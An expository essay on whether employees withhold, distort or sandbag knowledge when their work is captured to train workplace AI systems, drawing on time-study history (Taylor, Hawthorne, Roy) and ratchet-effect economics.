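# Do Workers Hold Back Knowledge When They Train the AI That May Replace Them?

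## How workers teach AI systems and what holding back means

Companies are building AI systems to do work that their employees do now, such as answering customers, settling insurance claims or preparing sales documents. Most of these systems start from a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to write, reason and operate other software. The model contains broad general knowledge but almost nothing about how a particular firm runs, such as which customers get exceptions, who has to approve what, and where the manual is out of date. Employees have that knowledge, so employers collect it from them by recording their work, asking them to write procedures, having them demonstrate tasks, and logging their corrections to the system's output.

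Workers who teach an AI system their job may have a reason to hold back some of what they know, because if the system learns the job well, their employer may later pay them less or replace them. This raises three separate questions: whether workers have an incentive to hold back, whether those who have it act on it, and whether the finished system is worse if they do. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the next. A worker with a strong incentive to hold back can still explain everything out of pride or habit, and a firm that doesn't get one worker's knowledge can get it from someone else.

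Cullen, Li and Li (2025) argue in *Labor as Capital*, an economics working paper, that AI systems will still need workers' knowledge even as the models improve. Even a system that reasons as well as a person would need examples from the particular workplace, and providing them is probably cheaper than leaving the system to learn on its own. They use the term "knowledge supply" for the recorded part of a person's work, from which a system could learn.

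### Four routes from a worker to a system

Passive recording uses software, microphones or cameras to capture a job as the worker does it, with no extra effort from the worker. Cullen and colleagues write that AI firms often request recordings of a client's best call-centre agents so that a model can copy how they solve problems and talk to customers. Office software can log an employee's clicks and copied fields and turn the log into a bot that repeats the routine. Recording can also capture skills that nobody has written down. In *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) point to a rollout among more than 5,000 customer-support workers of an assistant that had learned from successful workers' conversations. It raised productivity by 15 percent on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most.

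In April 2026 Meta began installing software on US employees' laptops that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and periodic screenshots. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that US staff could not opt out. Meta wanted the data to train agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future where agents "primarily do the work". *'We have heard your concerns'* (Hale, 2026) reported that by June employees could request half-hour pauses. Meta suspended the programme in September after protests and an internal leak of the collected data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

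Employees can rarely choose whether they are recorded. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of firms by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which 90 percent of US firms that collect data by monitoring their workers said that workers could not opt out. But employees do control where and how they work. In a later version of the same research, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, workers believed they had substantial control over how much of their knowledge became visible, for example by choosing between monitored and unmonitored channels. They may overestimate that control. Sum, Shi and Fox (2024), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, drew on Reddit posts and interviews and found that workers under surveillance lacked both information about the systems and a say in their use, though they still found small, everyday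 ways to resist. Some workers do not know that any data is being collected, so they cannot strategically hold back. Gausen, Mitra and Lindley (2024), in *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access*, distinguish systems that rely on workers to keep feeding them data from systems that mine the data without the workers' awareness.

Workers have more control over what they share when they write procedures. A worker writes down how to do a task, and the employer gives the text to an AI system as instructions. The current form is the "agent skill", which *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a package of instructions, examples, scripts and resources for a recurring piece of work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer tools for making them. The author of a skill decides what goes in, and a reader who does not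 know the job will have trouble noticing what is missing. Workers have less of this control when software writes the skill. COLLEAGUE.SKILL, a system that Song and colleagues mention, compiles a person's habits and rules of thumb from existing workplace materials.

A demonstration is a record of a person doing a task, from which a system learns to do it. An employer can request one, for example by asking a worker to share her screen while she processes a refund. The worker chooses the example if the employer lets her, sets the pace, and decides whether to use the shortcut she would normally use. She has less room to leave things out than someone writing instructions, because a refund with a missing step does not go through. Demonstrations also capture skills that are hard to describe. For example, robots can now learn movements from videos of people performing them.

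Feedback is a rating, comparison or correction of a system's output. Ekelhart and colleagues follow one imagined correction through a customer-support department. An assistant drafts an unsuitable reply, and a support worker replaces it with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The software logs both versions. A quality team reviews the log and turns the better version into a model answer, which the assistant can look up in later cases. Engineers then pair the two replies as an example of a worse and a better answer, use many such pairs to tune an adapter (a small trainable add-on to the model), and build the adapter into the next assistant. The worker controlled only whether to correct the draft and what to put in its place. By the end, nobody can readily remove her contribution.

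These routes overlap, so a worker gains less by holding back on only one of them. Someone who leaves a rule out of a written procedure may have already revealed it by following it on screen two hundred times in the past year.

### What counts as holding back

In a hypothetical case, an adjuster at a home insurer decides claims for water damage, and her employer is building a system to decide them instead. The policy excludes leaks that go on for months, but in practice the insurer pays if the leak was inside a wall and the customer reported it soon after finding it. The manual does not mention this exception. The adjuster learned it over years of cases, and now the insurer asks her to write down how she handles leaks.

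She writes that the insurer usually rejects claims for gradual leaks, which is true but omits what the system most needs. Leaving out useful knowledge while supplying only true information is called withholding. If she writes "always" instead of "usually", knowing better, that is distortion, which means supplying demonstrations, explanations or ratings that the worker knows are misleading. She could also distort through feedback, by approving the system's draft of a rejection letter to a customer the insurer should pay. Withholding is less risky, because she could say she forgot the detail or thought it obvious, while a false rule with her name on it would look bad to any colleague who read it. One would therefore expect withholding to be more common.

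Next, the insurer installs screen recording. The adjuster, who normally closes twenty claims a day, now closes twelve so that her managers will think a good adjuster can close only about that many. This is sandbagging, performing below one's ability so that others underestimate it. How much this hinders the AI system depends on how she does it. If she works slowly but decides each claim correctly, the recordings still show how to decide a claim, though the system gets fewer examples and her managers get a wrong idea of the pace. If she instead passes hard claims to her supervisor, pretending she can't handle them, the recordings never capture how she would decide them. Cullen and colleagues use the word more broadly. In their model, sandbagging is any withholding of knowledge to protect future pay, and in their survey it includes both working more slowly and avoiding monitored systems.

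Or she keeps closing twenty claims a day but settles the hard ones by phone on an unrecorded line, so the file shows the claim and the payment but not her reasoning. This is obstruction, which means producing as much as before while working in a way the system cannot learn from. Output figures therefore don't reveal it. Holding back is the general term for withholding, distortion and sandbagging. Obstruction can have the same motive, but it is a separate category because the adjuster has told no falsehood, omitted nothing the insurer asked for, and worked at full ability.

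All of these differ from shirking in motive. Shirking is doing less to save effort, whatever the effect on the AI system. An adjuster who leaves the exception out because she wants to go home hands in the same page as one who leaves it out to protect her job. But if the insurer canceled the AI project and still wanted the page for its own reference, the one who was withholding would add the exception, while the shirker would still leave it out.

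Two other adjusters might hand in the same page for different reasons. The first was taught years ago that the insurer never pays for gradual leaks and has not heard of the exception, so the omission is an honest error. The second decides such claims well by looking at photographs of the stain, but cannot say what she sees in them. She has tacit knowledge, which is skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. *LAIbor Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's line "We know more than we can tell" to explain how AI differs from traditional computing. An adjuster withholds knowledge from a written procedure only if she could have written it down. A system can still learn tacit skill in other ways. A few thousand photographs with her decisions attached may teach it what she cannot explain, though she can obstruct that kind of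 training if she wants to. An incomplete document is therefore weak evidence of withholding, however valuable the missing part is.

Finally, the adjuster could openly refuse to write the page. The insurer would then know what it was missing and could bargain, insist or ask someone else. Song and colleagues measured this kind of refusal. They had 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management work through a simulated task from their own field, extracted the knowledge in their answers, and asked whether it could go into an organisation's repository. When human professionals were to reuse the knowledge, 30 of 31 people agreed (96.8 percent), compared with 23 of 30 (76.7 percent) when AI systems were to reuse it. The sample is small, and the participants could refuse more freely than many employees can. The result also doesn't show whether the 23 who agreed had put everything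 they knew into their answers. People have less need to hold back quietly where they can safely refuse, so the rate of open refusal may be a poor guide to how often people hold back in workplaces where they dare not refuse.

### What the worker stands to lose

How much the adjuster loses if the system learns her job depends on what other work she could get. In economics, an outside option is what someone gets if a deal falls through, which for her is the next best job she could find. Economists use "rent" to mean what a worker gains from a job over that alternative.

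The employer also has an outside option, which is the one the AI system changes. Suppose the adjuster's work is worth $110,000 a year to the insurer, her next best job pays $60,000, and the insurer could still get $20,000 of value without her. Together they are $30,000 a year better off than apart. If they split that evenly, she earns $75,000, of which $15,000 is rent. Suppose a system that has learned from her then raises the insurer's fallback to $40,000. They are now only $10,000 a year better off together, so an even split gives her $65,000, and she loses two thirds of her rent even though she keeps her job. Once the fallback passes $50,000, the insurer is better off without her at any wage she would accept. This mechanism is central to Cullen and colleagues' model, in which AI raises what a firm can produce with a position left empty.

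Her loss stays at $15,000 a year only as long as her next best job still pays $60,000. If every insurer buys a similar system, the pay for that job falls too. This wider fall in pay is the loss that matters to hired experts, such as doctors or lawyers whom a data company pays to write examples and rate answers for AI developers. Robert Wolfe of Rutgers University and Aayushi Dangol call this trade the "expert data gig economy". An employee risks her own job, with an employer who can also reward or punish her. A hired expert typically has no job to lose at the firm that will use the system, but she risks lowering the price of her occupation's work. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* reports a sign that such prices can move. It describes a working paper which found that where AI can do most of the work, clients choose freelancers more by price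 and less by experience. But if enough of her colleagues take the assignment, the expert will face that loss whether or not she takes it herself.

### The argument for holding back

The case that workers have an incentive to hold back rests on six premises.

1. The worker has knowledge that the firm lacks and that she could pass on.
2. Passing it on would lower her future income.
3. She realises this.
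4. Holding back is cheap for her and hard for the employer to detect.
5. She is pivotal, meaning that her own choice to share or hold back changes what the system can do.
6. No payment or promise makes up for the loss.

Let *L* be the income a worker would lose if the AI system mastered what she knows, *p* the amount by which her sharing raises the chance that it will, *c* the cost of holding back, including the risk that her employer finds out, and *b* any reward she gets only if she shares. Roughly, she gains by holding back when *pL* > *c* + *b*. In the adjuster's case, a loss of $10,000 a year for five years makes *L* $50,000. If she alone knows how to decide the hard claims and *p* is 0.6, holding back is worth $30,000 to her. If eleven colleagues are explaining the same things and *p* is 0.02, it is worth $1,000, and a slight risk of a reprimand would outweigh it.

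Survey evidence supports the first premise, though it is self-reported. Cullen and colleagues asked 1,039 employed Americans whether they had expertise that their employer's documents and training materials did not contain. In areas such as client interaction, project management and data analysis, more than 80 percent said they had some or a lot, and at least 40 percent said they had a lot. Workers may have overstated their expertise. Some of this expertise will also be tacit, while the premise is about knowledge that workers could hand over.

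The second premise fails when the AI system makes the worker who trains it more valuable. Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, model workers who can invest in training an AI "twin" that reproduces their personal way of working. The twin might help a worker do better work faster, or it might eventually replace her. An adjuster who expects the system to take the dull claims and leave her the interesting ones, at the same pay or better, has a reason to teach it well. The third premise is needed because workers act on what they expect, so a worker may hold back out of fear even if her job is safe, and won't if she wrongly believes it is. Many workers may not have connected training AI with what happens to their jobs. When Cullen and colleagues gave respondents two scenarios about which data would be most useful for building an AI model, only 17 percent picked the examples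 from expert workers both times.

Holding back is difficult to detect because, as Cullen and colleagues assume in their model, a firm cannot observe what an individual worker knows and so cannot write a contract that demands it. But holding back can still disadvantage the worker. Ekelhart and colleagues note that a worker who stops feeding information to an AI assistant may have to give up the tool that organises her work. The adjuster who doesn't correct the assistant's bad drafts also has to put up with them.

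Whether she is pivotal depends on her colleagues and the archive. Her silence changes nothing if all eleven colleagues explain the exception, but the outcome depends on her alone if they all keep quiet. The archive matters because past files may show dozens of gradual leaks that the insurer paid for. Under the sixth premise, a reward affects her choice only if it depends on sharing, so a flat bonus for everyone in the department leaves *b* at zero. She must also be able to believe any promise of future pay or employment. In the model of Cullen and colleagues, the firm cannot commit today to next period's wage, so such a promise is worth nothing.

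Even if all six premises are true, they don't establish that holding back makes the finished system worse. An insurer that tests its system on old claims will see it reject customers whom the adjusters paid, and can look for the reason. Distortion may do more damage than withholding, because someone has to find and remove the false rule before the system can learn the right one from another source. How bad the result looks also depends on the measure. If the exception applies to 3 percent of claims, a system that lacks it but is otherwise perfect decides 97 percent of claims correctly, but wrongly rejects every customer the exception was meant to protect.

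## Why workers slowed down under time study

Factory managers in the late nineteenth century had much the same problem as the insurer. They wanted to know how long each job really took, but they had to learn this from workers whose pay depended on the answer. Many workers slowed down in response. Engineers, government investigators and sociologists described this behaviour for about a hundred years, and their accounts are still some of the best evidence on how people perform when an employer studies their work to change its terms. Most of that evidence concerns how fast people worked rather than what they knew.

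### How a time study sets a piece rate

A time study is the direct timing of a job to set a standard for it. In the form that became usual, an analyst writes down the method, splits the job into elements (short steps such as clamping a part or drilling a hole), and times each element over several repetitions. The average total is the observed time. The worker may have been going faster or slower than normal, so the analyst multiplies the observed time by a rating, in which 100 percent means a normal pace and 90 percent means a slower one. The analyst then adds an allowance for rest, personal needs and unavoidable delays:

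standard time = observed time × rating × (1 + allowance)

Under piecework, an employer pays by the unit, not by the hour. It sets the piece rate by dividing the amount it aims to pay a worker per hour by the standard number of pieces per hour.

Suppose a firm wants a machinist who drills brackets to earn about $24 an hour, and it adds a 20 percent allowance to her drilling time for rest and delays. At her normal pace, a bracket takes her five minutes, or six with the allowance, so she can make ten an hour. The table shows what happens if she takes six and a quarter minutes per bracket while the analyst is timing her, then returns to her normal pace.

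| During the study | Observed time | Rating | Standard time | Rate per bracket | Later earnings at ten an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She works normally | 5.00 min | 100% | 6.00 min | $2.40 | $24 |
| She slows down and the analyst doesn't notice | 6.25 min | 100% | 7.50 min | $3.00 | $30 |
| She slows down and the analyst partly corrects for it | 6.25 min | 90% | 6.75 min | $2.70 | $27 |
| She slows down and the analyst fully corrects for it | 6.25 min | 80% | 6.00 min | $2.40 | $24 |

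Whether slowing down works depends on the rating, which is the analyst's judgement of how hard the worker is trying. If she just moves slowly, the analyst may notice. She is better off adding steps that look necessary, such as wiping the clamp each time or measuring the hole twice, or running the drill more slowly than the metal requires. Both the slow pace and the extra steps are sandbagging, and the extra steps are also distortion.

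Once the rate is in place, she has a second decision. At $3.00 a bracket she could make ten an hour and earn $30, but the firm would see her earning 25 percent more than it intended and might time the job again. If it cut the rate to $2.40, ten brackets would earn her $24. If she stops at nine, she earns $27 and may keep the $3.00 rate. Compared with stopping at nine, making ten gains her $3 an hour until the cut and loses her $3 an hour afterwards, so it pays only if the cut comes more than halfway through the life of the job. Economists call this second kind of restraint the ratchet effect and have built formal models of it.

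### Taylor's account of soldiering

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who pioneered time study, joined the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia in 1878 as a labourer, became a machinist, and was soon a gang boss over the men he had worked beside. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) recalled that the machinists, who were on piecework, had agreed to limit output on every machine in the shop to about a third of a good day's work. They told each newcomer exactly how much to produce and drove out those who produced more.

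As a gang boss, Taylor tried to break the workers' limit on output. He fired men, lowered wages and cut piece prices. He also trained inexperienced workers who promised him a fair day's work, but the others pressed them into slowing down too. Machines began to break in ways that looked accidental, and the men blamed him for overdriving them. He ended that by making each man pay part of the cost of repairs. After about three years the machines were producing much more, in many cases twice as much. Yet when friends among the workmen asked whether they should turn out more work, he told them that in their place he would fight against it as they were doing, because they would have to work harder and would earn no more. This is strong evidence that the incentive was real, because Taylor thought soldiering a great evil and had cut the piece prices himself.

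"Soldiering" was the American word for deliberately working slowly. Taylor (1911), in *Shop Management*, divided it into two kinds. Natural soldiering, which the previous section called shirking, comes from the ordinary wish to take it easy. Systematic soldiering comes from the worker's reasoning about his relations with other people. Taylor thought workers did most of it with the aim of "keeping their employers ignorant of how fast work can be done", which makes it sandbagging.

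In his account, employers decide how much each class of worker should earn in a day. Once they are convinced that a man can do more work, they sooner or later find a way to make him do it for little or no extra pay. They usually wait for proof, and the best proof is a record of the fastest time in which anyone has done the job. A worker who sets such a record raises his own wages for a while, but everyone who does the job after him has to work harder for the old pay. So the older men taught the younger ones not to set records and pressured anyone who seemed likely to.

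Taylor also described soldiering among men who earned a flat daily wage. They had no piece rate to protect, but they held back because they feared that the employer would one day use records of their output to set one. A salaried employee whose screen recordings might later train an AI system is in a similar position, because working well today can hurt her only through what the employer may do with the recordings.

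Frederick Taylor blamed soldiering, or deliberately working slowly, partly on workers' mistaken belief, as he saw it, that higher output would put people out of work. His example was shoemaking, where machinery had made shoes so cheap that people bought many more and the industry employed more workers than before. But an industry can grow over decades even if a particular shop lays people off next month, and a worker deciding how fast to work has reason to consider layoffs in their own shop.

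Taylor's best-known success shows what the workers had to fear. At the Bethlehem Steel Company, a gang of about 75 men was loading pig iron onto railway cars at roughly 12.5 tons per man per day, for $1.15. After studying the work, Taylor set a task of about 47.5 tons and paid $1.85 to those who met it. He presented this as a gain for both sides, and men who could keep up did earn 60 percent more. But the price of loading a ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9 cents. Loading the 80,000 tons in the yard would have taken about 6,400 days of labour at the old pace and took fewer than 1,700 at the new one. Workers who suspected that demonstrating a faster pace would lower the price of the work and leave less of it to go round would have been right.

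The gang could not easily have prevented this by agreeing to go slowly, because Taylor needed only one willing worker to show that the pace was possible. He and his colleagues watched all 75 men for three or four days, picked out four, and inquired into their characters. Their rule was to deal with one man at a time, and they started with the one known for placing a very high value on a dollar.

Taylor wanted workers' knowledge as well as more speed. He considered every tradesman's principal asset to be the traditional knowledge of his trade, which workers passed on by word of mouth and almost never wrote down. As foreman at Midvale, he judged that his men together had ten times his own knowledge and skill. Under his system, managers would take on "the burden of gathering together all of the traditional knowledge" and reduce it to rules, laws and formulae. They would then give each worker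 written instructions at least a day in advance. He expected soldiering to disappear because workers who met their tasks would earn 30 to 100 percent above the usual wage.

Taylor had a stake in his account because he was promoting a remedy for the slowdowns he described. Historians have disputed much of the pig-iron story. Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, examined how firms applied scientific management, as people came to call Taylor's approach, and found that their practices only superficially resembled what Taylor and his followers described. Taylor's testimony about why workers slowed down is more believable than his testimony about how happily they stopped doing so, because the former includes admissions against his own side.

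### The Watertown strike and Hoxie's investigation

In August 1911, a foundry worker at the US Army's Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts refused to work while being timed with a stopwatch. The arsenal's moulders, skilled men who made the moulds for metal castings, then went on strike for about a week. Taylor wrote the same year that workers under his system had never gone on strike. Aitken's *Scientific Management in Action* is a study of the Watertown strike.

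The dispute soon reached Congress. A special committee heard witnesses from October 1911 to February 1912, and the House of Representatives published their testimony in three volumes as *The Taylor and Other Systems of Shop Management*. In *Scientific Management*, an early history of the movement, the economist Horace Drury (1915) summed up the committee's verdict as guarded approval of some features and condemnation of others. From 1915 Congress attached a ban on stopwatch studies to army spending bills.

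The moulders refused openly instead of quietly holding back. As government employees, they could appeal to politicians, which the machinists at Midvale could not. When a delegation of arsenal employees met Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, they objected to "speeding up", according to the newspaper report *Management of Arsenals*. The moulders' complaint was different from fear of dismissal, and Drury noted that the arsenal had discharged nobody when it introduced the system.

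It is hard to tell how much slack time study uncovered at Watertown. General William Crozier, the army's chief of ordnance, argued that jobs there took less time mainly because workers had better instructions, and that they weren't exerting themselves more. If so, the old times were long because workers lacked know-how, and there was little soldiering to remove. But Drury also passed on Crozier's account of a job on which the study saved no time because the man doing it was already an earnest workman. We would expect that result if other men had been holding something back. Crozier was defending the system, and one job is very little evidence either way. More generally, a long job time looks the same whether the worker was hiding a faster method or had never learned one.

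Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, conducted the broadest contemporary inquiry. He worked for the Commission on Industrial Relations, which Congress had created to study working conditions and which published its final report in 1915. Hoxie visited some thirty factories with Robert Valentine, who represented the employers' point of view, and John Frey, who edited the moulders' union journal. His book *Scientific Management and Labor* challenged the claim that time study was scientific, because the result depended on whom the analyst chose to time, how many readings he took, which ones he threw out, and how large an allowance he added. Hoxie also found that some employers cut rates, although the movement had promised that they would not.

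Hoxie reprinted an editorial from the moulders' journal that anticipates the present argument about AI and the employer's outside option. Its writer held that a wage worker's one great asset was his craft knowledge. The gravest danger of the new system, in the writer's view, was that employers would collect that scattered knowledge, organise it, and hand it back to workers as detailed instructions, each covering only a small task. The worker would then have no knowledge to bargain with.

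### Investigators who took jobs in the shops

Taylor and many employers blamed unions for teaching workers to limit output. Mathewson (1931), in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*, tested that belief by studying workers without a union. He and his assistants took ordinary jobs, lived among workers and talked to them, and he interviewed managers. They collected more than two hundred instances of restriction from roughly a hundred workplaces. Workers held back because they feared a rate cut or a layoff, because colleagues pressed them to, or because they had a grievance. In some cases their own supervisors told them to slow down, for instance to hide irregular output from higher management. The study shows that restriction occurred without unions and in many industries, but it cannot show how common restriction was, because Mathewson collected cases and did not sample workers.

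In November 1931 researchers at the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric plant near Chicago that made telephone equipment, moved fourteen men into a separate room, known as the Bank Wiring Room. Nine of the men wired banks of terminals, three soldered the connections, and two inspected the work. An observer sat in the room for about six months while a second researcher interviewed the men elsewhere. The plant paid them under a form of group piecework, so each man's pay depended mostly on what the whole department produced. Roethlisberger and Dickson published the official account in *Management and the Worker* (1939).

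The men considered two finished units, or about 6,600 connections, a day's work for a wireman, which was about 10 percent below the company's target of 7,312. They mocked anyone who went well past their own figure, and sometimes punched him on the upper arm, which they called "binging". They also disapproved of men who did too little. Their reported output was steadier than the observer's count because they saved part of a good day's work to report on a bad one. Talking About Organizations' *Management & the Worker* recounts that the room had also divided into two cliques. A wireman's output depended more on his place among these groups than on his ability. The slowest wireman had the highest score on an intelligence test and the third highest on a dexterity test.

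The men told the interviewer that if they produced more, the company would cut the rate or lay somebody off. Roethlisberger and Dickson did not accept this explanation, partly because the men had not been through such a rate cut themselves. They thought the limit served to protect the group from interference. But workers in 1932 could have feared a rate cut at Hawthorne because they had heard what employers did elsewhere. Their fear of layoffs was also reasonable, since the study ended in May 1932 because the Depression had left the plant with too little work.

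Donald Roy, a sociologist, worked as a drill operator in a machine shop for most of a year in 1944 and 1945 and kept a daily record of his output and of what people said. He published the main results in 1952 as *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop*. He found that his group "was restricting production day in and day out" in more than one way.

On jobs with a generous piece rate, operators worked quickly until they had earned about $1.25 an hour and then stopped, often well before the shift ended. Roy called this quota restriction. On jobs with a tight rate, where even hard work would barely beat the guaranteed wage of about 85 cents, they slowed down drastically and took the guarantee, which he called goldbricking. As a result, his own hourly earnings fell into two clusters, one near the quota and the other well below it. Goldbricking was mostly shirking, because the operator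 got the same 85 cents whatever he did, although it could also help persuade management that the rate was too low. Quota restriction cost the operators money every day, but a workmate explained to Roy that if anyone turned in much more, the company would time the job again and cut its price.

Roy's notes also show how operators behaved while the analyst was watching. In *Money and Motivation* (1955), William Foote Whyte used the notes to describe an experienced operator teaching a newcomer to plan his performance in advance and include movements he would drop once the rate was fixed. This is the clearest case in the early literature of workers distorting a demonstration, because they intended the study to record the wrong method.

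### Fear, group norms, fatigue or a game

Workers may have slowed down under time study because they feared rate cuts. Other explanations are group norms, tiredness, and the pleasure of making a game of dull work. Several may be true at once, and they predict different things.

Fatigue is the weakest explanation. Tired people slow down gradually, and sooner on heavy jobs than on light ones, but Roy's operators stopped at the same earnings on different jobs and then sat about with energy to spare. Taylor observed men limiting the output of their machines even when a large increase would have required no extra work, which a wish to save effort can't explain.

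Norms clearly mattered at Hawthorne and Midvale, but we still need to explain why the group set a ceiling and why it chose that level. If one man's record lowers everybody's rate, a group that fears rate cuts has reason to punish record-setters. The punch on the arm may have been a way to prevent those cuts. Some norms have other sources, such as a desire for fairness. Taylor timed an energetic labourer who walked briskly to work but dawdled with an empty wheelbarrow so that he wouldn't do more than a lazy neighbour on the same pay. That labourer had no secret to keep from his employer.

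The sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator in 1974 and discovered that he was in the plant where Roy had worked thirty years before. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) he asked why workers worked as hard as they did, reversing the usual question. He argued that operators treated reaching the quota, or "making out", as a game, which made the hours pass and gave them standing with their workmates. Roy had described similar satisfactions in a 1953 article on quota achievement. The game explains well why workers rushed to reach the quota and lost interest when it was out of reach. It explains less well why they capped their output, because players usually like a higher score. Burawoy's colleagues would not turn in more than 140 percent of the standard, and they gave the old reason, that management would cut the rate.

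The timing of Roy's study helps separate fear of rate cuts from fear of layoffs. Wartime labour was scarce in early 1945, so an operator who worked faster was unlikely to put a colleague out of work, yet operators still kept to the output ceiling. At Hawthorne in 1932, either fear could have led workers to limit their output.

A proper test would change one thing at a time. An employer could guarantee piece rates for the life of a job in some randomly chosen departments and not in others. If output jumped only where workers had the guarantee and believed it, fear of rate cuts was holding it down. If it jumped only after the employer also promised not to lay anyone off, the workers had been protecting jobs. Keeping individual output private would show how much depended on pressure from colleagues, who can't punish output they can't see. Operators who still stopped at a round number under all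 these conditions would be playing a game or following a habit. None of these shop-floor studies ran such a test, though economists have since run parts of it in the laboratory. Taylor reported that good workers gladly went at full speed for a large and permanent increase in pay. But he chose the workers, supervised them closely and changed their methods, so his results can't isolate the effect of the promised pay.

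### From the pace of a job to the know-how in it

A time-study analyst could record only what the worker chose to perform, and an AI system that learns from demonstrations has the same limit. But a time study needs only an accurate time for the job, which the machinist can spoil by working slowly. The insurance adjuster would still reveal her method if she worked slowly. To hide it, she has to do the job differently while she is being recorded, as Roy's workmate advised. That is harder to keep up over a year of screen recordings than over an hour with an analyst, and her customers would suffer for it.

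Restricting output also did more to delay employers from learning the true pace of a job than to stop them. Drury thought that on a job workers repeat often, an employer who fought over ordinary piece rates for long enough would eventually learn the true pace. Time study revealed it sooner, so it helped employers most on jobs that kept changing. If the same holds for know-how, an adjuster gains little by hiding how she handles a common type of claim, which the insurer will see hundreds of times, and more by hiding how she handles a rare one.

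Machinists at Midvale could also watch one another. They told each new man the agreed pace when he arrived, and everybody could see who was exceeding it. Adjusters who work from home can't see their colleagues at work, so one who leaves the exception for hidden leaks out of her written procedure can't tell whether the other eleven have already included it in theirs.

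## The ratchet effect: hiding ability from an employer who raises the target

The drill operators in Roy's machine shop gave up money every day because they expected the rate to be cut if they worked fast for a week. Since about 1980, economists have worked out when holding back like this makes sense. The worker must know something about her ability or the job that the employer doesn't, the two must deal with each other repeatedly, and the employer must be unable to commit to keeping the rate unchanged after seeing what she can do.

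### A piece-rate example

Suppose a worker earns $1 a piece and would want at least 50 cents for the effort of making each one. She has been making ten pieces a week and could make fourteen. If she does, her pay rises by $4, of which $2 makes up for the extra effort, so she is $2 better off that week. The employer notices and cuts the rate to about 71 cents, so that fourteen pieces pay $10.

| | Pay | Cost of effort | What she clears |
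|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pieces at $1 | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Fourteen pieces at $1 | $14 | $7 | $7 |
| Fourteen pieces after the cut | $10 | $7 | $3 |

She now loses $2 in every later week compared with staying at ten. If the job lasts more than one further week, she loses more than she gained in the fast week. But the employer may never cut the rate, and then she gains $2 every week. If the job is long and the employer will cut the rate either right after the first fast week or never, she should hold back if she thinks a cut is more likely than not.

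The employer can't cut the rate for everyone without losing slower workers. Suppose the next best job in town would leave any of its workers $3 a week after effort. A slower colleague, who can make only ten pieces and spends 70 cents of effort on each, clears exactly $3 at the old rate and would leave if it fell. As long as the fast worker also makes ten, the employer can't tell the two apart and has to pay both $1 a piece. The fast worker's rent of $2 a week comes entirely from the employer's inability to tell them apart.

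The firm also loses when she holds back. If each piece is worth $1.50 to the firm, it makes $5 a week from her ten pieces and would make $7 from fourteen at the old rate. A promise never to cut the rate would therefore leave both sides $2 better off. But once she has made fourteen, the firm can cut the rate and make $11. She knows this, so she doesn't believe the promise.

### From Soviet targets to a general result

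The problem first became prominent in discussions of Soviet planning. If a factory beat its target, planners raised the next one, so its manager had a reason not to beat it by much. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled this mathematically over many periods, with the enterprise weighing today's reward against harder targets later.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. A factory earns a bonus of $1 for each unit above its target, and each year the planner moves the target a fifth of the way towards the latest output. One extra unit this year raises next year's target by 0.2 units, the following year's by 0.16, and so on. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the bonuses lost to these higher targets are worth 80 cents today, so the net gain from the extra unit is 20 cents. In general, the share of the bonus that remains is *r*/(*r* + *λ*),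 where *r* is the interest rate and *λ* is the fraction of the gap that the planner closes each year.

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) replaced this fixed rule with a planner who learns from the firm's output and then chooses the terms that suit the planner best. The planner cannot commit in advance to other terms. They considered two types of firm and pay that rises in a straight line with performance. In their model, the planner sets harder targets out of self-interest, as in the piece-rate example.

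Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, dropped both restrictions. In their model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The project's cost is *c* = *β* − *e*, where *β* is how inefficient the firm naturally is and *e* is the effort its manager makes to cut costs. The regulator sees only *c*, so it can't tell whether a low cost comes from an efficient firm or a hard-working manager. Laffont and Tirole proved that if a firm's efficiency can take any value within some range, no first-period scheme gets every firm to reveal how efficient it is.

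The proof starts by supposing that some scheme gets every firm to reveal how efficient it is. A firm that has revealed itself earns no rent in the second period, because the regulator pays it just enough to stay. It could instead ease off slightly in the first period and pass for a slightly less efficient firm. Because small changes near the best level of effort hardly matter, halving the deception halves the later gain but cuts the present loss to about a quarter. The firm therefore always gains from a small enough deception, which contradicts the supposition that the scheme reveals every firm.

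A large first-period payment meant to get efficient firms to reveal their low costs could also attract a less efficient firm, which could strain to hit the low cost once, take the money and quit before the harder terms arrive. In the model, firms of different efficiency tend to produce at the same cost, which economists call pooling. Roy's operators did something similar when they stopped at the same hourly earnings. Laffont and Tirole also mention a report of garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

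The ratchet effect disappears if the regulator can commit itself. It then offers the same scheme in both periods, in effect promising not to use what it learns in the first. Laffont and Tirole argue that such promises are rare because one government can't bind the next, and because it is costly or impossible to write a contract about tasks and technologies that nobody can describe yet.

Gibbons (1987), in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, returned to factory work. The firm doesn't know how difficult the job is and can't see how hard the worker is trying. Gibbons found that if neither side can commit to future behaviour, no way of paying the worker, by the piece or otherwise, will stop her from restricting output. Lazear had argued in 1986 that a suitable sequence of piece rates would solve the problem. The two results are compatible because Lazear, unlike Gibbons, assumed that the employer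 could commit to its future rates.

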